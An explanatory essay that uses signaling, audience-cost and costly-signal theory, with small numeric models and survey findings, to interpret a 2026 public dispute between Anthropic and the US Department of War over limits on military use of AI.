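# Reading public conflicts between AI labs and governments as strategic signaling

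## What counts as a signal in a public dispute

On 27 February 2026 Pete Hegseth, the US Secretary of War, directed his department to designate the AI company Anthropic a "Supply-Chain Risk to National Security" and told military contractors to stop doing business with it. Five days later his Under Secretary, Emil Michael, sent Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, new contract language and wrote, "I think we are very close here." Both messages appear in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), and they are hard to reconcile as evidence of what the Department of War wanted.

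Governments both buy from and regulate the companies that build advanced AI, and disputes between the two sides often play out partly in public, through ultimatums, interviews, open letters and lawsuits. Any of these moves may reveal what a party will really do, or it may be an attempt to get better terms. Two bodies of work in political science help tell the difference. One concerns audience costs, the penalty that a leader's own supporters impose for backing down from a public commitment. The other concerns two-level games, negotiations in which each negotiator must also satisfy people on its own side. Both rest on signaling, a simpler idea developed by economists.

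### Signals, types and resolve

A signal is any observable act or statement that may change what others believe about the actor. In *Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics*, Rosenstock (2023) counts press releases and ethics principles among the signals that AI companies send, along with what a company leaves unsaid or visibly fails to do. Neither companies nor officials can choose which of their signals outsiders will read. Michael wrote his email for one reader, but many more people could read it after a lawsuit made it public.

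An actor's type is the hidden fact about it that an observer wants to learn. In a dispute between a company and a government, the type that matters most is how much each side values its position, meaning what the company would give up to keep a limit on the use of its product, or what the government would give up to remove that limit. Resolve is the willingness to accept the harm of a rupture rather than concede. It depends on both the actor's type and how much harm the rupture would do. A company may care a great deal about a principle and still have little resolve because the rupture would bankrupt it.

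The phrase "the government's resolve" can mislead, because a government consists of many officials who may want different things. The district court saw two courses of action inside the government in early 2026, one toward a contract and one toward punishment. Assigning a single type to the whole Department of War is therefore a guess.

### Why words alone may not inform

Cheap talk is a statement that the speaker loses nothing by making or going back on. It can work well between people who want the same thing. Wojtowicz and DeDeo (2025) explain in *Undermining Mental Proof* that it fails when people have reasons to lie, even for honest speakers, because listeners discount everyone's statements alike.

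Both sides of the Anthropic dispute made statements that have this problem. Hegseth wrote that the Department's position "has never wavered and will never waver." Amodei wrote that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" grant the access that the Department wanted. An outsider can learn little from either statement alone, because a less determined secretary or a less scrupulous chief executive would also have had reason to write it if he thought it would improve the terms. Rosenstock argues that an AI company's declaration of ethical commitment signals ethical intent only if the companies that make such declarations reliably go on to behave ethically.

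Supporters may punish a leader who breaks a public vow, which gives the leader a reason to keep it. The vow is informative only if that penalty exists, and whether it does is an empirical question.

### Spence's example

Michael Spence's *Job Market Signaling* (1973) sets out the conditions under which an act can credibly convey information that words cannot. In its model, some job applicants will produce 1 unit of value and others will produce 2. The employer cannot see which applicants are more productive, but can see how much education each one has. Education does not make anyone more productive in this example, but it is harder for the less productive applicants to get. Getting y units of education requires y in money and effort from them, and only half that from the more productive.

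Suppose the employer guesses that anyone with at least a certain amount of education, y*, is worth 2, and pays those people 2 and everyone else 1. Getting more than y*, or some but less than y*, doesn't raise anyone's wage, so each applicant chooses either no education and a wage of 1 or exactly y* and a wage of 2. Three values of y* show what can happen.

| Education required (y*) | Less productive applicant's wage minus cost | More productive applicant's wage minus cost | Who gets the education |
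|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 1.2 | 1.6 | Both |
| 1.5 | 0.5 | 1.25 | Only the more productive |
| 2.5 | −0.5 | 0.75 | Neither |

When y* is 1.5, only the more productive applicants get the diploma, so the employer can infer productivity from it. Game theorists call this separating. When y* is 0.8 everyone gets the diploma, and when it is 2.5 nobody does. Both are cases of pooling, in which the employer learns nothing about any one applicant. Less productive applicants skip the diploma if 2 − y* is less than 1, and more productive ones get it if 2 − y*/2 is greater than 1, so the types separate whenever y* lies between 1 and 2.

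Spence showed that an act is informative when it is worth its cost to one type of actor and not to another. People sometimes summarize this as "costly signals are credible," which leaves out the difference between types. In his model, if education cost both groups the same, they would make the same choice, however expensive it was. Wojtowicz and DeDeo point out that the difference can also lie in the benefits, when both types face the same cost but one gains more from acting.

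The signal can also be wasteful. If the two groups are the same size and nobody can signal, the employer pays everyone the average, 1.5. With y* at 1.5, the employer can identify the more productive applicants, but they end up with only 1.25 after the cost of signaling.

### Pooling and separating in a dispute

Most contract disputes resemble the case where a signal costs every company the same but some gain more from sending it. Imagine two companies, each with a government contract worth 10, and each facing a demand to drop the same restriction on its product. The committed company values the restriction at 15 and the casual company values it at 4. A public vow never to drop it costs neither company anything and might win better terms, so both make the vow, and observers can't tell which company is committed. At the deadline, refusing the demand means losing the contract. Only the committed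 company will accept that loss, so observers can now tell the two apart.

Refusing a contract distinguishes a committed company from a casual one only when the stakes are the right size. If the contract is worth 3, both companies refuse, and if it is worth 20, both sign. So a company that turns down a small contract has shown little. A company that gives in to a ruinous threat has not shown that its principle was a pretence, because even a company that valued the principle at 15 would have given in. The net cost of refusing matters too. If refusing a contract worth 10 brings in new customers worth 8, the company loses only 2, and the casual company will also refuse.

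The same reasoning applies to governments. A department that drops one of several interchangeable suppliers gives up almost nothing, so the act is weak evidence of how much it cares. Hegseth told Anthropic that he had many other vendors. On 7 March, however, *Top Pentagon official recalls the 'whoa moment'* (Ma, 2026) reported an official's account of how defense leaders had realised that Anthropic was indispensable. If the official was right, the Department gave up a lot by banning Anthropic, which makes the ban better evidence of resolve than a ban on an easily replaced vendor would have been. The six-month phase-out in Hegseth's announcement weakens this inference somewhat because it delayed much of the loss.

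Spence's job market model differs from such disputes in two ways. First, his employer hires repeatedly and eventually learns how productive each worker is, which corrects mistaken beliefs. Outsiders watching a government and an AI company see few rounds, and may never learn what either side would have done if pushed harder. Second, his applicants are numerous and enter the market too rarely to build a reputation for honesty, and he says that signaling costs replace the reputation that more prominent players have. The leading AI companies and the Department of War are prominent players, so their statements may be somewhat credible simply because they will need people to believe them in the future.

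Spence also distinguishes signals, which a person can alter, from indices, which are fixed attributes, a distinction he took from the political scientist Robert Jervis. The nearest thing to an index in a public dispute is a record that predates it. Anthropic's usage policy for the Department had always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, and nobody could add those limits retroactively once the dispute had started. Past conduct is harder to stage than new statements, though the parallel with an index is loose because a company might have included the limits with a future dispute in mind.

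### Three questions that news coverage merges

People reporting on a public standoff tend to ask whether a party is serious. That combines at least three questions: whether the party will hold its position, whether its stated reason is the real one, and whether the two sides are still negotiating a deal.

Spence remarks in a footnote that a characteristic may signal one ability and not another, because its cost varies with only one of them. Similarly, giving up a contract worth 10 to keep a restriction separates companies by how much they value the restriction, but not by why they value it. A company that fears its product will kill the wrong people, a company that fears lawsuits and a company that has noticed that customers like the restriction could each value it at 15. All three refuse the contract, so they pool on motive, meaning that the refusal doesn't reveal which reason a company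 has.

Suppose a company refuses to sell a face-recognition system to a police force, citing the system's error rate. Its engineers do think the system is unreliable, so the reason is sincere, though the refusal is also profitable because it attracts customers who dislike surveillance. A year later the government threatens to cut the company off from all public contracts, and the company sells despite its genuine concern. A rival that privately worries only about being sued might falsely give the same reason and never sell. Either company could have been negotiating with the police the whole time.

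The same distinctions apply to the events of early 2026. Anthropic agreed during the negotiations to give up most of its limits on military use but refused to give up two, so whether it "held its position" depends on which limits one counts. Two courts disagree about the government's real reason. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California concluded in August that officials had punished Anthropic for criticising them in public. The court allowed for mixed motives by asking whether the company's speech was a substantial factor, and then whether the officials would have acted without it. In September the majority opinion in the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), which dealt with a parallel exclusion under a different statute, found "ample support" for the security concern. The majority held that the Department had acted on the company's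 refusal of a contract term, not its views about regulating AI. One judge dissented. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, Anthropic asked on 13 October for a rehearing before the full court, and the case was still open in November.

Outsiders found it just as hard to tell whether a deal was still possible. Amodei said on 5 March that the two sides had had "productive conversations" over the previous several days. Michael then posted that there was "no active" negotiation, as Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO apologizes for leaked memo calling OpenAI staff 'gullible'*. Both statements could be true, since talks can end quickly, but a reader who took either as a description of the whole week would have been wrong.

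### Bargaining theater

Bargaining theater is a public stand that a speaker takes to get better terms in a deal it still wants, and that it would soften if pressed. Companies and governments can both do it, and it doesn't imply bad faith, since asking for more than one expects to get is a legitimate way to open a negotiation. The stated reason may also be sincere. A chief executive may believe what he says about autonomous weapons and still announce a stricter limit than the one he would sign, and a defense secretary who sincerely thinks that no vendor should restrict lawful military operations may still set a deadline that he would extend. Theater overlaps with bluffing, which means making a public commitment that one would abandon if challenged, but a bluffer may want no deal at all and only hope that the other side goes away.

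Each side of the Anthropic dispute has given observers grounds for suspicion. In an internal memorandum of 2 March, Michael accused the company of using the negotiations for its own public relations. Lazarus (2026) described Michael as the Pentagon's most aggressive public combatant in the standoff, who called himself "one of the best deal guys" and had accused Amodei of a "God complex." The insult may have been a dealmaker's tactic or simply his opinion. A tactical negotiator and a sincere critic can both easily use harsh language, so it does not help to tell them apart.

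Behavior under pressure is a more useful signal. Anthropic let Hegseth's deadline of 27 February pass without giving up its two remaining limits, so its defense of them is hard to dismiss as theater. Hegseth had threatened the designation three days before the deadline and then carried it out, so the threat was not theater either. Yet the Department was still interested in a contract after its own ban. The district court thought it plausible that officials would have quietly made a deal after punishing the company in public. On that reading, the punishment was meant partly to deter other contractors from arguing. The D.C. Circuit majority's account suggests a simpler explanation, that the Department wanted one contract term and was still willing to deal with a company that would accept it.

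Michael's email is consistent with either account. He did not write it for the public, but he wrote it to the person he was bargaining with, so it does not necessarily show what he thought. In the same message, he told Amodei that he was running out of time, which negotiators say to hurry the other side and which is sometimes also true.

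## How a public vow can become costly to break

Michael lost nothing by telling Amodei in private that he was running out of time. To make the other side believe such a warning, a bargainer can arrange to lose something if it turns out to be false.

The economist Thomas Schelling gives the classic example in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960). A buyer values a house at $20,000 but wants to pay no more than $16,000. The seller has no reason to believe that $16,000 is his limit, since any buyer would say so. The buyer therefore makes an enforceable bet with a third party, under which he forfeits $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000. Paying $17,000 would now leave him $2,000 worse off than walking away, so once he shows the seller the contract, the seller has reason to believe his limit.

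In *Domestic Political Audiences and the Escalation of International Disputes* (1994), the political scientist James Fearon gave a leader's own public the role of the third party. In his model, two leaders face off in public, and at any point either can attack, concede or raise the stakes. A leader who concedes incurs audience costs, which grow the longer the confrontation lasts. A leader who isn't prepared to fight does better to concede early, while these costs are low, so each side can learn about the other's willingness to fight from how long it holds out.

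### A small model of a vow

Suppose a government wants a company to drop a limit on the use of its product. The company values the limit at v and would lose c from a rupture with the government. If the government presses and the company gives in, the company gets 0. If it refuses, it keeps the limit but suffers the rupture, so it gets v − c. It therefore refuses if v is at least c.

Now suppose that the company first vows in public never to drop the limit, and that its staff, customers and investors will punish it by an amount a if it breaks the vow. Giving in now leaves it with −a, so it holds if v − c is at least −a, or equivalently if v is at least c − a. With c at 100 and a at 30, the threshold falls from 100 to 70.

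| Value of the limit (v) | Gives in without a vow | Gives in after a vow | Holds | Effect of the vow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0 | −30 | −50 | None: it gives in either way |
| 80 | 0 | −30 | −20 | It holds, and would otherwise have given in |
| 120 | 0 | −30 | 20 | None: it holds either way |

After the vow, companies that value the limit at between 70 and 100 refuse when they would otherwise have given in. A refusal without a vow shows that a company values the limit at 100 or more, but a refusal after a vow shows only that it values the limit at 70 or more, because the company may also be refusing out of fear of its own supporters.

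The vow can also hurt the company that makes it. If the government presses anyway, the company with a v of 80 ends up with −20, when it would have had 0 by keeping quiet and giving in. It gains from the vow only if the vow makes the government less likely to press.

The same calculation applies to a government department. Its v is what it would gain from removing the limit, its c is what it would lose by doing without the product, and its a is the ridicule its officials would face for not enforcing a deadline.

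The model includes Fearon's growing penalty if a starts at zero and rises by 10 for every week the dispute stays in the news. A company with a v of 50 loses 10 if it gives in after one week. If it gives in after five weeks it loses 50, the same as in a rupture, and beyond that point it prefers the rupture, though it might never have chosen to be that stubborn.

### What the penalty depends on

Fearon assumed that audiences punish retreat and said little about why. Slantchev's *Audience Costs Theory and Its Audiences* lists five assumptions that together produce Fearon's result. Backing down must hurt the leader more than just losing what is in dispute would. This extra harm must grow as the crisis escalates, and it must be able to grow until the leader prefers war to conceding. The leader must have no other way to coerce the opponent, and the leader's threats must not make conceding worse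 for the opponent.

At least the last two assumptions fail in disputes between companies and governments. Either side can sue, and a company's public vow may make it embarrassing for officials to drop the matter, so if both sides commit themselves, both may be unable to back down. The first three assumptions are factual claims about particular audiences, and whether audiences punish retreat is disputed.

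Slantchev also writes that if a leader persuades the public that a cause is important, the public may punish him for abandoning it, whatever he did or didn't promise. His example is India before its 1962 war with China. Prime Minister Nehru had kept the border negotiations secret for years until the opposition forced him to publish the letters. The outcry was so strong that his government refused to make concessions, and Slantchev thinks a dispute that might have been settled privately became intractable.

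A company can get into the same position. If engineers joined it because of its limits on military use, they may leave when it drops those limits, even if the chief executive never vowed to keep them. An observer who looks only for vows will underestimate how hard it is for the company to change course. Others can also make a dispute public, as they did with Nehru. A court may release a company's emails, or an employee may leak a memo.

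### When a bluff pays

A company with a v below 70 gives in when the government presses, even after a vow. It may still gain by vowing, because the government may not press. If the government yields with probability p, the company gets v with probability p and −a otherwise. It therefore gains from vowing if

pv − (1 − p)a > 0, which is the same as p > a/(v + a).

Bluffing is worthwhile for a company with a v of 50 and a penalty of 30 only if p exceeds 30/80, or 37.5%. With the same penalty and a v of 20, p has to exceed 60%. The companies most tempted to bluff care a good deal, but not quite enough to keep the vow.

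In *Military Threats*, Slantchev uses the 1936 remilitarization of the Rhineland as an example of a successful bluff. The French let Hitler's troops in because they thought he would quite probably fight, but he would not have attacked if they had resisted. In 1939, Britain and France were committed to fight but failed to convince Hitler of it.

Suppose an observer thinks v is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 150, and that the government yields to a vow 37.5% of the time. Before any vow, the chance that the company would hold is 33%, since it holds only if v is 100 or more. If it vows, the observer can conclude that v is at least 50. Half of the companies in that range would have held anyway, 30% hold only because of the vow, and 20% are bluffing. The chance that the company will hold therefore rises from 33% to 80%, although the company gave up nothing to make the vow.

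If the penalty for retreat were zero, every company would vow and the observer would be back at one in three.

### Spending money instead

The company could also pay a sunk cost, for instance by buying national advertisements about its limit. When the government presses, that money is gone whether the company holds or gives in, so the company still holds only if v is at least 100. Observers can use the spending to infer which type of company they are looking at, as they can with a diploma in Spence's model, but the spending can't change the company's type.

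Fearon (1997), in *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests*, compared sinking costs with tying hands. He found that leaders never bluff with either method in equilibrium, where nobody can gain by changing only their own behavior. Leaders do better on average by tying their hands, even though this creates a greater risk of war.

The small model gives the same results when the company can choose how much to stake. Suppose 60% of governments would drop their demand if they were sure the company would hold firm, and the other 40% would press regardless. Suppose also that governments press any company that stays silent.

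| | Spends 60 up front | Vows, with a penalty of 60 for retreat |
|---|---|---|
| Companies that send the signal | v of 100 or more | v of 40 or more |
| Companies that send it and then give in | None | None |
| Average result for the company, over all values from 0 to 150 | 8 | 40 |
| Chance of a rupture | 13% | 29% |

Whether a company spends money or makes a vow, 60 is the smallest cost that keeps bluffers out. A company that would fold under pressure can get at most 60% of v by spending money, and its v is below 100, so it won't pay 60. With the vow, a company with a v below 40 would lose 60 by breaking it in the 40% of cases where the government presses, which outweighs what it would gain in the other 60%.

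Tying hands is better for the company than advertising because every company that vows goes on to hold, so it never incurs the penalty for breaking its vow. The advertiser spends its money every time, which cancels the whole benefit. If v is 120, a company that spends 60 has 20 left on average, the same as if it had said nothing and accepted the rupture, while a company that vows has 80. The extra ruptures come from companies with a v between 40 and 100. They would have given in without a vow, and 40% of the time they meet a government that presses anyway.

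### Why Fearon's leaders never bluff

Bluffs were possible in the small model when the penalty was fixed at 30. The company most tempted to bluff is one that would almost hold, with v just under c − a. It gains from vowing only if p, the chance that the other side will yield, is greater than a/c. A penalty therefore stops all bluffing only if the penalty divided by the cost of a rupture is at least p. With a penalty of 30 and a rupture cost of 100, some companies would gain by bluffing whenever p is above 30%.

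In Fearon's model, leaders choose the size of their signals, which makes small signals suspicious. If 60% of governments believed a vow with a penalty of 30, every company with a v above 20 would make one, and 38% of them would be bluffing. Governments that realized this would press more often. A company that means to hold can avoid the problem by choosing a penalty of 60, since it doesn't expect to incur it. Observers may then suspect that a company choosing a penalty of only 30 is bluffing.

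Slantchev's *Military Threats* explains the reasoning behind sunk costs. The game has many equilibria, and leaders bluff in most of them. Those equilibria hold only if the opponent oddly takes an unexpectedly large signal as a sign of weakness. Fearon rules them out with the Intuitive Criterion, which holds that if only a resolved leader could gain from sending a signal, the opponent should conclude that the sender is resolved. When resolved leaders can count on that inference, they send a larger signal that bluffers can't match. The argument also requires that some leaders value the issue highly enough.

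Companies often cannot choose the penalty for breaking a vow. It depends on how angry customers and employees become, which a chief executive can influence only somewhat, by making the vow more explicit or writing it into contracts. An observer is therefore usually safer starting from the assumption that the penalty is fixed and some vows are bluffs. Fearon's model rules out bluffs, but he treated it as a puzzle that the reasoning doesn't seem to work in every real case.

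### Four ways to pay

Quek (2020), in *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms*, argues that installment costs and reducible costs belong alongside Fearon's two methods. Quek sorts the four by whether the sender bears the cost now or later, and by whether the cost depends on the sender carrying out its threat.

| Mechanism | When the sender pays | A company | A government |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sunk cost | Now, whatever it does later | Buys national advertisements about its limit | Holds a military exercise far from the disputed border |
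| Tied hands | Later, and only if it backs down | Promises customers refunds if it drops the limit | Vows on television to defend an ally |
| Installment cost | Later, whatever it does | Signs a five-year contract, with no exit clause, for outside audits of the limit | Keeps nuclear weapons on an ally's soil |
| Reducible cost | Now, but it recovers some of the cost if it carries out the threat | Moves its servers out of a country that it threatens to leave | Evacuates families from a base before a possible war |

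Installment costs are easy to mistake for sunk costs. The money spent building a nuclear base abroad is a sunk cost, but Quek estimates that running the base costs about $260 million a year, and those future payments are installment costs. An ally judging whether the United States will stay can consider both, though the future payments are less certain because the United States may stop making them.

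A reducible cost is a part of the cost of carrying out a threat that the sender pays in advance. Quek compares it to packing one's bags before threatening to move out. In the small model, a company that has already paid 20 of the 100 that a rupture would cost has only 80 left to pay, so it now holds if v is at least 80. A vow with a penalty of 20 would have the same effect on its choice under pressure. But the company that prepaid loses its 20 even if the government never presses, while the company that vowed loses 20 only if it gives in.

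Quek uses reducible costs to explain why inexpensive gestures sometimes impress opponents. When President Kennedy announced the blockade of Cuba on 22 October 1962, he also said that he had evacuated the families of personnel at the US base at Guantánamo. Soviet military intelligence later reported an order to prepare American hospitals for casualties. The report reached the Soviet leader, Khrushchev, shortly before he proposed a peaceful settlement in his letter of 26 October. Both steps would have reduced American losses in a war without making an American victory more likely. Khrushchev had other alarming reports that day, so the hospital report alone may not have prompted his proposal.

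Quek tested the four mechanisms in December 2017 in experiments with 1,707 American adults recruited through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. Each participant read that Country X had threatened war unless Country Z withdrew from some territory. They also read what kind of cost was attached to the threat and how large that cost was, which was 0, 2 or 10 on a scale where 10 meant extremely costly. Participants then rated how likely X was to carry out the threat, from 0 (very unlikely) to 6 (very likely).

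| Mechanism | Cost 0 | Cost 2 | Cost 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sunk cost | 3.42 | 2.99 | 4.27 |
| Tied hands | 4.45 | 4.18 | 4.91 |
| Installment cost | 4.00 | 3.85 | 4.35 |
| Reducible cost | 3.11 | 4.04 | 4.95 |

A small cost didn't raise credibility for sunk costs, tied hands or installments. Scores were slightly lower at a cost of 2 than at 0, though the differences were small enough to be chance. This fits Fearon's suspicion that a half-hearted signal reveals a lack of resolve. A large cost raised credibility for sunk costs and tied hands, but for installments the rise from 0 to 10 was not statistically significant. Only reducible costs improved credibility both from 0 to 2 and from 2 to 10.

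Scores are not comparable across rows. A threat that costs nothing should be equally believable in all four experiments, yet its score ran from 3.11 to 4.45, probably because of how Quek had to word each description. A threat with free tied hands scored higher than one with a sunk cost of 10, which no theory of signaling would predict. Comparisons within each row are safer, but they measure only what people with no stake in the matter find believable about two unnamed countries, not whether the countries they believe are the ones that follow through.

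*Decoding Intentions* (2023), a report by Imbrie, Daniels and Toner for Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, applies the four mechanisms to AI, covering both governments and companies. One of its examples is Anthropic's decision to hold back its chatbot Claude until another company had released a similarly capable product, which the report treats as a costly signal of restraint. In Quek's terms, the lost head start is mostly a sunk cost. Anthropic could not recover it, and losing it would not keep the company from rushing a later release. If the product was ready, the delay is good evidence of what the company valued at the time. A company whose product still had faults could have lost little by waiting and given the same reason.

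### Acts that do two things at once

Few real signals fit in a single row of Quek's table. Slantchev (2004) argues in *Military Coercion in Interstate Crises* that mobilizing an army sinks costs, because the state cannot recover the money it spends. Mobilizing also ties the state's hands, even without an audience, because it raises the state's chance of winning and so makes fighting more attractive compared with backing down.

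Preparing a lawsuit costs a company money and makes its threat to break with the government easier to carry out. The company pays its lawyers whether or not it files, and good preparation improves its chances in court. If the work costs 10 and lowers the expected cost of a rupture from 100 to 80, a company that values its position at 85 will now hold firm. Paying to qualify a second supplier does the same for a government department. Observers should give such acts more weight than the amount spent would suggest.

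In Slantchev's model, the probability of war rises and then falls as the challenger's interest in the territory grows. A challenger that cares little doesn't mobilize, and no war follows. One that cares a moderate amount mobilizes and then attacks. One that cares a great deal mobilizes so heavily that the opponent backs down without a war. By the same reasoning, very heavy preparation by a company or government department may come before a settlement, and moderate preparation may be the more dangerous sign.

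An upfront cost can also make up for a weak penalty for breaking a promise. Martin (2010), in *International Institutions*, studies agreements whose members punish broken promises, but not severely enough to stop every state from breaking them. She cites a finding that members of military alliances break their commitments in wartime about 25% of the time. If joining is free, unreliable states join as readily as reliable ones and then cheat. A moderate entry cost keeps the unreliable states out, but a cost that is too low does not, and one that is too high keeps reliable states out as well.

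In the small model, when 60% of governments yield to a believable vow and a rupture means a loss of 100, a penalty of 60 stops all bluffing. If the company's supporters would impose a penalty of only 30, the company can make up the difference by spending 30 up front. Only companies with a v of 70 or more will then find the vow worthwhile, and all of them will hold to it. Upfront spending can therefore make a vow informative even when the penalty for breaking it is modest.

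### When the penalty is too small

Sawada, Boleslavsky and colleagues (2026), in *Designing Signals for Deterrence*, ask what a state should do if its audience costs can't get large enough. In their model, a challenger doesn't know whether a defender is resolved or unresolved. A large audience cost can make an unresolved defender fight rather than retreat after a vow. It can also keep an unresolved defender from making the vow at all, so that a vow identifies the resolved one. When the cost is too small for either effect, the unresolved defender sometimes vows and then backs down.

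Small audience costs then lead to more war than sunk costs do. The challenger knows that some vows are bluffs, so it tests them and sometimes meets a defender that meant what it said. Very large audience costs can also lead to more war, because they lock in defenders that would rather have conceded. Similarly, a government that presses a company after a public vow could end up with a rupture it didn't want, either because it mistook a sincere vow for a bluff or because the vow locked in a company that would otherwise have given in.

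Sawada and colleagues propose that a state decide in advance, before it knows how much it will care about a future dispute, which costly action it will take at each level of resolve. It can still choose whether to fight or back down. Because the rule fixes what each action means, the action no longer has to be expensive enough to deter imitators, and the smallest visible cost is enough. If high resolve is likely, the best rule has the state spend money when its resolve is low, so that doing nothing signals high resolve. They suggest that laws and automated systems could hold the state to such a rule, and point to US military alert levels, which already link levels of threat to costly actions that adversaries can see.

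A company might approximate this by having independent trustees vote, at the start of any dispute, on whether a limit is worth losing the contract over, and publish the result. The vote would inform outsiders only if the chief executive couldn't influence it, because a chief executive who could would want a vote to hold firm in every dispute.

The size of the penalty matters even more for promises about the distant future. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) examines how the United States could convince its adversaries that it wouldn't use very powerful AI to threaten their survival. One option is a public promise backed by audience costs. But the penalty would have to exceed what even an aggressive American government expected to gain by breaking the promise, which might be enormous. Otherwise such a government could promise restraint, wait until it had the technology, and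 then break its word.

Patell and Guest doubt that the usual audiences would do much to deter the United States from breaking a vow. American voters might not punish a leader for breaking a promise to a foreign adversary, especially if the United States benefited. Other countries normally punish a state that breaks its promises by treating it worse in later dealings, but this matters little to a state that no longer needs them. Patell and Guest are more hopeful about cases in which adversaries are unsure whether the United States will become that powerful or would want to misuse its power, because a modest increase in confidence may then be enough to prevent a war.

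Company promises have a milder form of the same weakness. Suppose that customers would impose a penalty of 30 on a company for dropping a limit, and that keeping the limit costs 20 in lost sales when the company announces it. At first, the company loses less by keeping its promise. If the market grows until the limit costs 500, the same penalty will no longer deter the company from dropping it. An observer therefore has to compare the penalty with what the limit costs when the promise is tested, which may be much more than it cost when the promise was made.

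Patell and Guest also warn that an actor's type can change, because the people who make decisions leave or change their minds. In a dispute over AI, a new defense secretary may not care about a predecessor's ultimatum, and a lab's new chief executive may regard an old vow as someone else's mistake. Successors will probably also face a smaller penalty for dropping the commitment, since supporters find it harder to accuse them of breaking their own word.

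## What experiments and historical studies say about audience costs

A vow binds a leader only if someone would punish him for breaking it. Historical cases of broken vows may understate that punishment, because leaders choose when to threaten and when to retreat, and presumably avoid the retreats that would hurt them most. Survey experiments avoid this problem because the researcher decides who retreats, but they ask people about an imaginary president.

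### A president who threatens and then does nothing

*Domestic Audience Costs in International Relations* (Tomz 2007) provided the first direct evidence of audience costs. American respondents read about a country that had invaded its neighbor. Some read that the president said the United States would stay out, and it did. Others read that he threatened to send troops but sent none. The United States does nothing in both stories, so any gap in approval comes from the threat and the retreat. The president who had made the threat did worse by 16 percentage points. The gap was wider the further he had escalated before backing down, as Fearon assumed, and it was especially clear among politically active citizens. Asked why they disapproved, 72% objected that he had said one thing and done another.

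If people want leaders to be consistent, they should also object when a president promises to stay out of a conflict and then goes in. Levy, McKoy and colleagues (2015), in *Backing Out or Backing In?*, therefore added this case. In the summer of 2014 they gave each of 2,226 Americans, recruited through Mechanical Turk, one of six versions of the invasion story.

| What the president said | What he did | Did he cite new information? | Respondents who approved |
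|---|---|---|---|
| Would stay out | Stayed out | No | 51% |
| Would send troops | Stayed out | No | 29% |
| Would send troops | Stayed out | Yes | 65% |
| Would send troops | Sent troops | No | 53% |
| Would stay out | Sent troops | No | 41% |
| Would stay out | Sent troops | Yes | 51% |

The president scored 22 points lower after dropping the threat than after staying out from the start. Breaking the promise to stay out lowered the score by 12 points compared with threatening and going in, though with the margin of error the difference could be anywhere from 4 to 19. The sample was much younger than American adults overall (86% were under 44, compared with 44%), but Levy and colleagues found similar results in subgroups.

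The smaller penalty, for breaking a promise to stay out, is the more relevant one for AI companies. A company that vows never to allow some use of its product is promising restraint, like the president who says he will stay out, while a department's ultimatum is closer to the threat to send troops. Other researchers repeated the experiment in July and August 2021 (*Backing Out but Backing In Audience Costs?*, 2022). Their respondents again punished the president who dropped a threat, but supported one who broke his promise to stay out as much as one who had been consistent. Levy and colleagues had suggested that such a promise might count for less because people may hear "we will stay out" as "we will stay out for now." They did not test a vow containing the word "never," which leaves less room for that reading.

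### What respondents were punishing

Tomz's comparison combines two effects, because the president who retreats has both made a threat and broken his word, while the other president has done neither. In *Decomposing Audience Costs*, Kertzer and Brutger (2016) call punishment for the broken word an inconsistency cost and punishment for the threat itself a belligerence cost. Only the inconsistency cost can tie a leader's hands, because the belligerence cost is sunk once the threat is made. Kertzer and Brutger separated the two in an experiment and concluded that earlier surveys may have overstated how much people mind inconsistency.

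The figures from Levy and colleagues suggest that the belligerence cost was small in their sample. If many respondents had disliked threats as such, the president who threatened and then fought should have been less popular than the one who stayed out, but the two were about equally popular (53% and 51%). This is only a rough check, because some respondents may have disliked the threat but liked the war.

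People may also be judging competence, since a president who makes a threat and then backs down has evidently misjudged something. *What is the mechanism underlying audience costs?* (2019) criticizes earlier survey scenarios for mixing such reasons. One of its two authors writes in Duck of Minerva's *Why Audiences (Mostly) Don’t Care about Reputation in Foreign Policy* (2019) that audiences care more about whether a leader seems competent than about the nation's reputation, and that earlier research overestimated audience costs.

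Answers to some of Levy and colleagues' follow-up questions support the same conclusion. Both kinds of broken commitment raised the share of respondents who thought other countries would doubt future American promises by more than 30 points. But dropping a threat raised the share who called the president incompetent by more than 30 points, while breaking a promise to stay out raised it by only 8. If respondents had punished only the loss of credibility, the two presidents should have lost about the same amount of approval. Levy and colleagues warn that respondents may not have treated these questions as separate.

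If audiences punish leaders for backing down partly because it looks incompetent, a good explanation should reduce the penalty. Matthew Levendusky and Michael Horowitz tested this in 2012 with a president who says that new information has changed his mind. According to Levy and colleagues, 39% of respondents in that experiment approved of a president who threatened and then backed down for this reason, and 33% approved of one who never got involved, a difference that could be due to chance. In Levy and colleagues' own survey, the president with an excuse did better than the one who stayed out, by 65% to 51%. His excuse combined new intelligence with the agreement of military experts, and when a follow-up tested the two separately, each reduced the penalty.

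Excuses probably work less well in real disputes than they did in the surveys. Respondents read as fact that the president had received new information, and nobody in the story accused him of making it up. In a real dispute, the other side and the leader's domestic rivals would both have reason to make that accusation.

### The penalty compared with the alternative

A leader who has made a threat must either back down or carry it out, so the size of the penalty for backing down means little unless it is compared with the penalty for going to war. In *The Political Costs of Crisis Bargaining*, Trager and Vavreck (2011) criticize Tomz for not making this comparison. They measured approval after every outcome of a crisis, including war, in two large experiments with representative samples.

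Read the same way, the table above shows that a president who has made a threat gets 53% approval if he sends troops and 29% if he retreats, a 24-point incentive to fight. If he can cite new information, retreating gets him 65%, a 12-point incentive to back down. A threat therefore hardly commits a president who expects to find a believable excuse. The scenarios also left out casualties and defeat, which would make real wars less popular than this one.

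These experiments all concern military force, but Chaudoin (2012) ran one on trade policy, which is closer to a contract dispute. Some respondents learned that their leader had broken a trade agreement. Those who already supported or opposed free trade reacted little, and only those with no opinion on trade minded the inconsistency. By analogy, engineers with strong views on military AI would respond mainly to what their company now permits, and a broken promise would matter more to people who hadn't thought about the subject. The analogy doesn't show whether either group would act on its reaction.

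### Looking for the penalty in real crises

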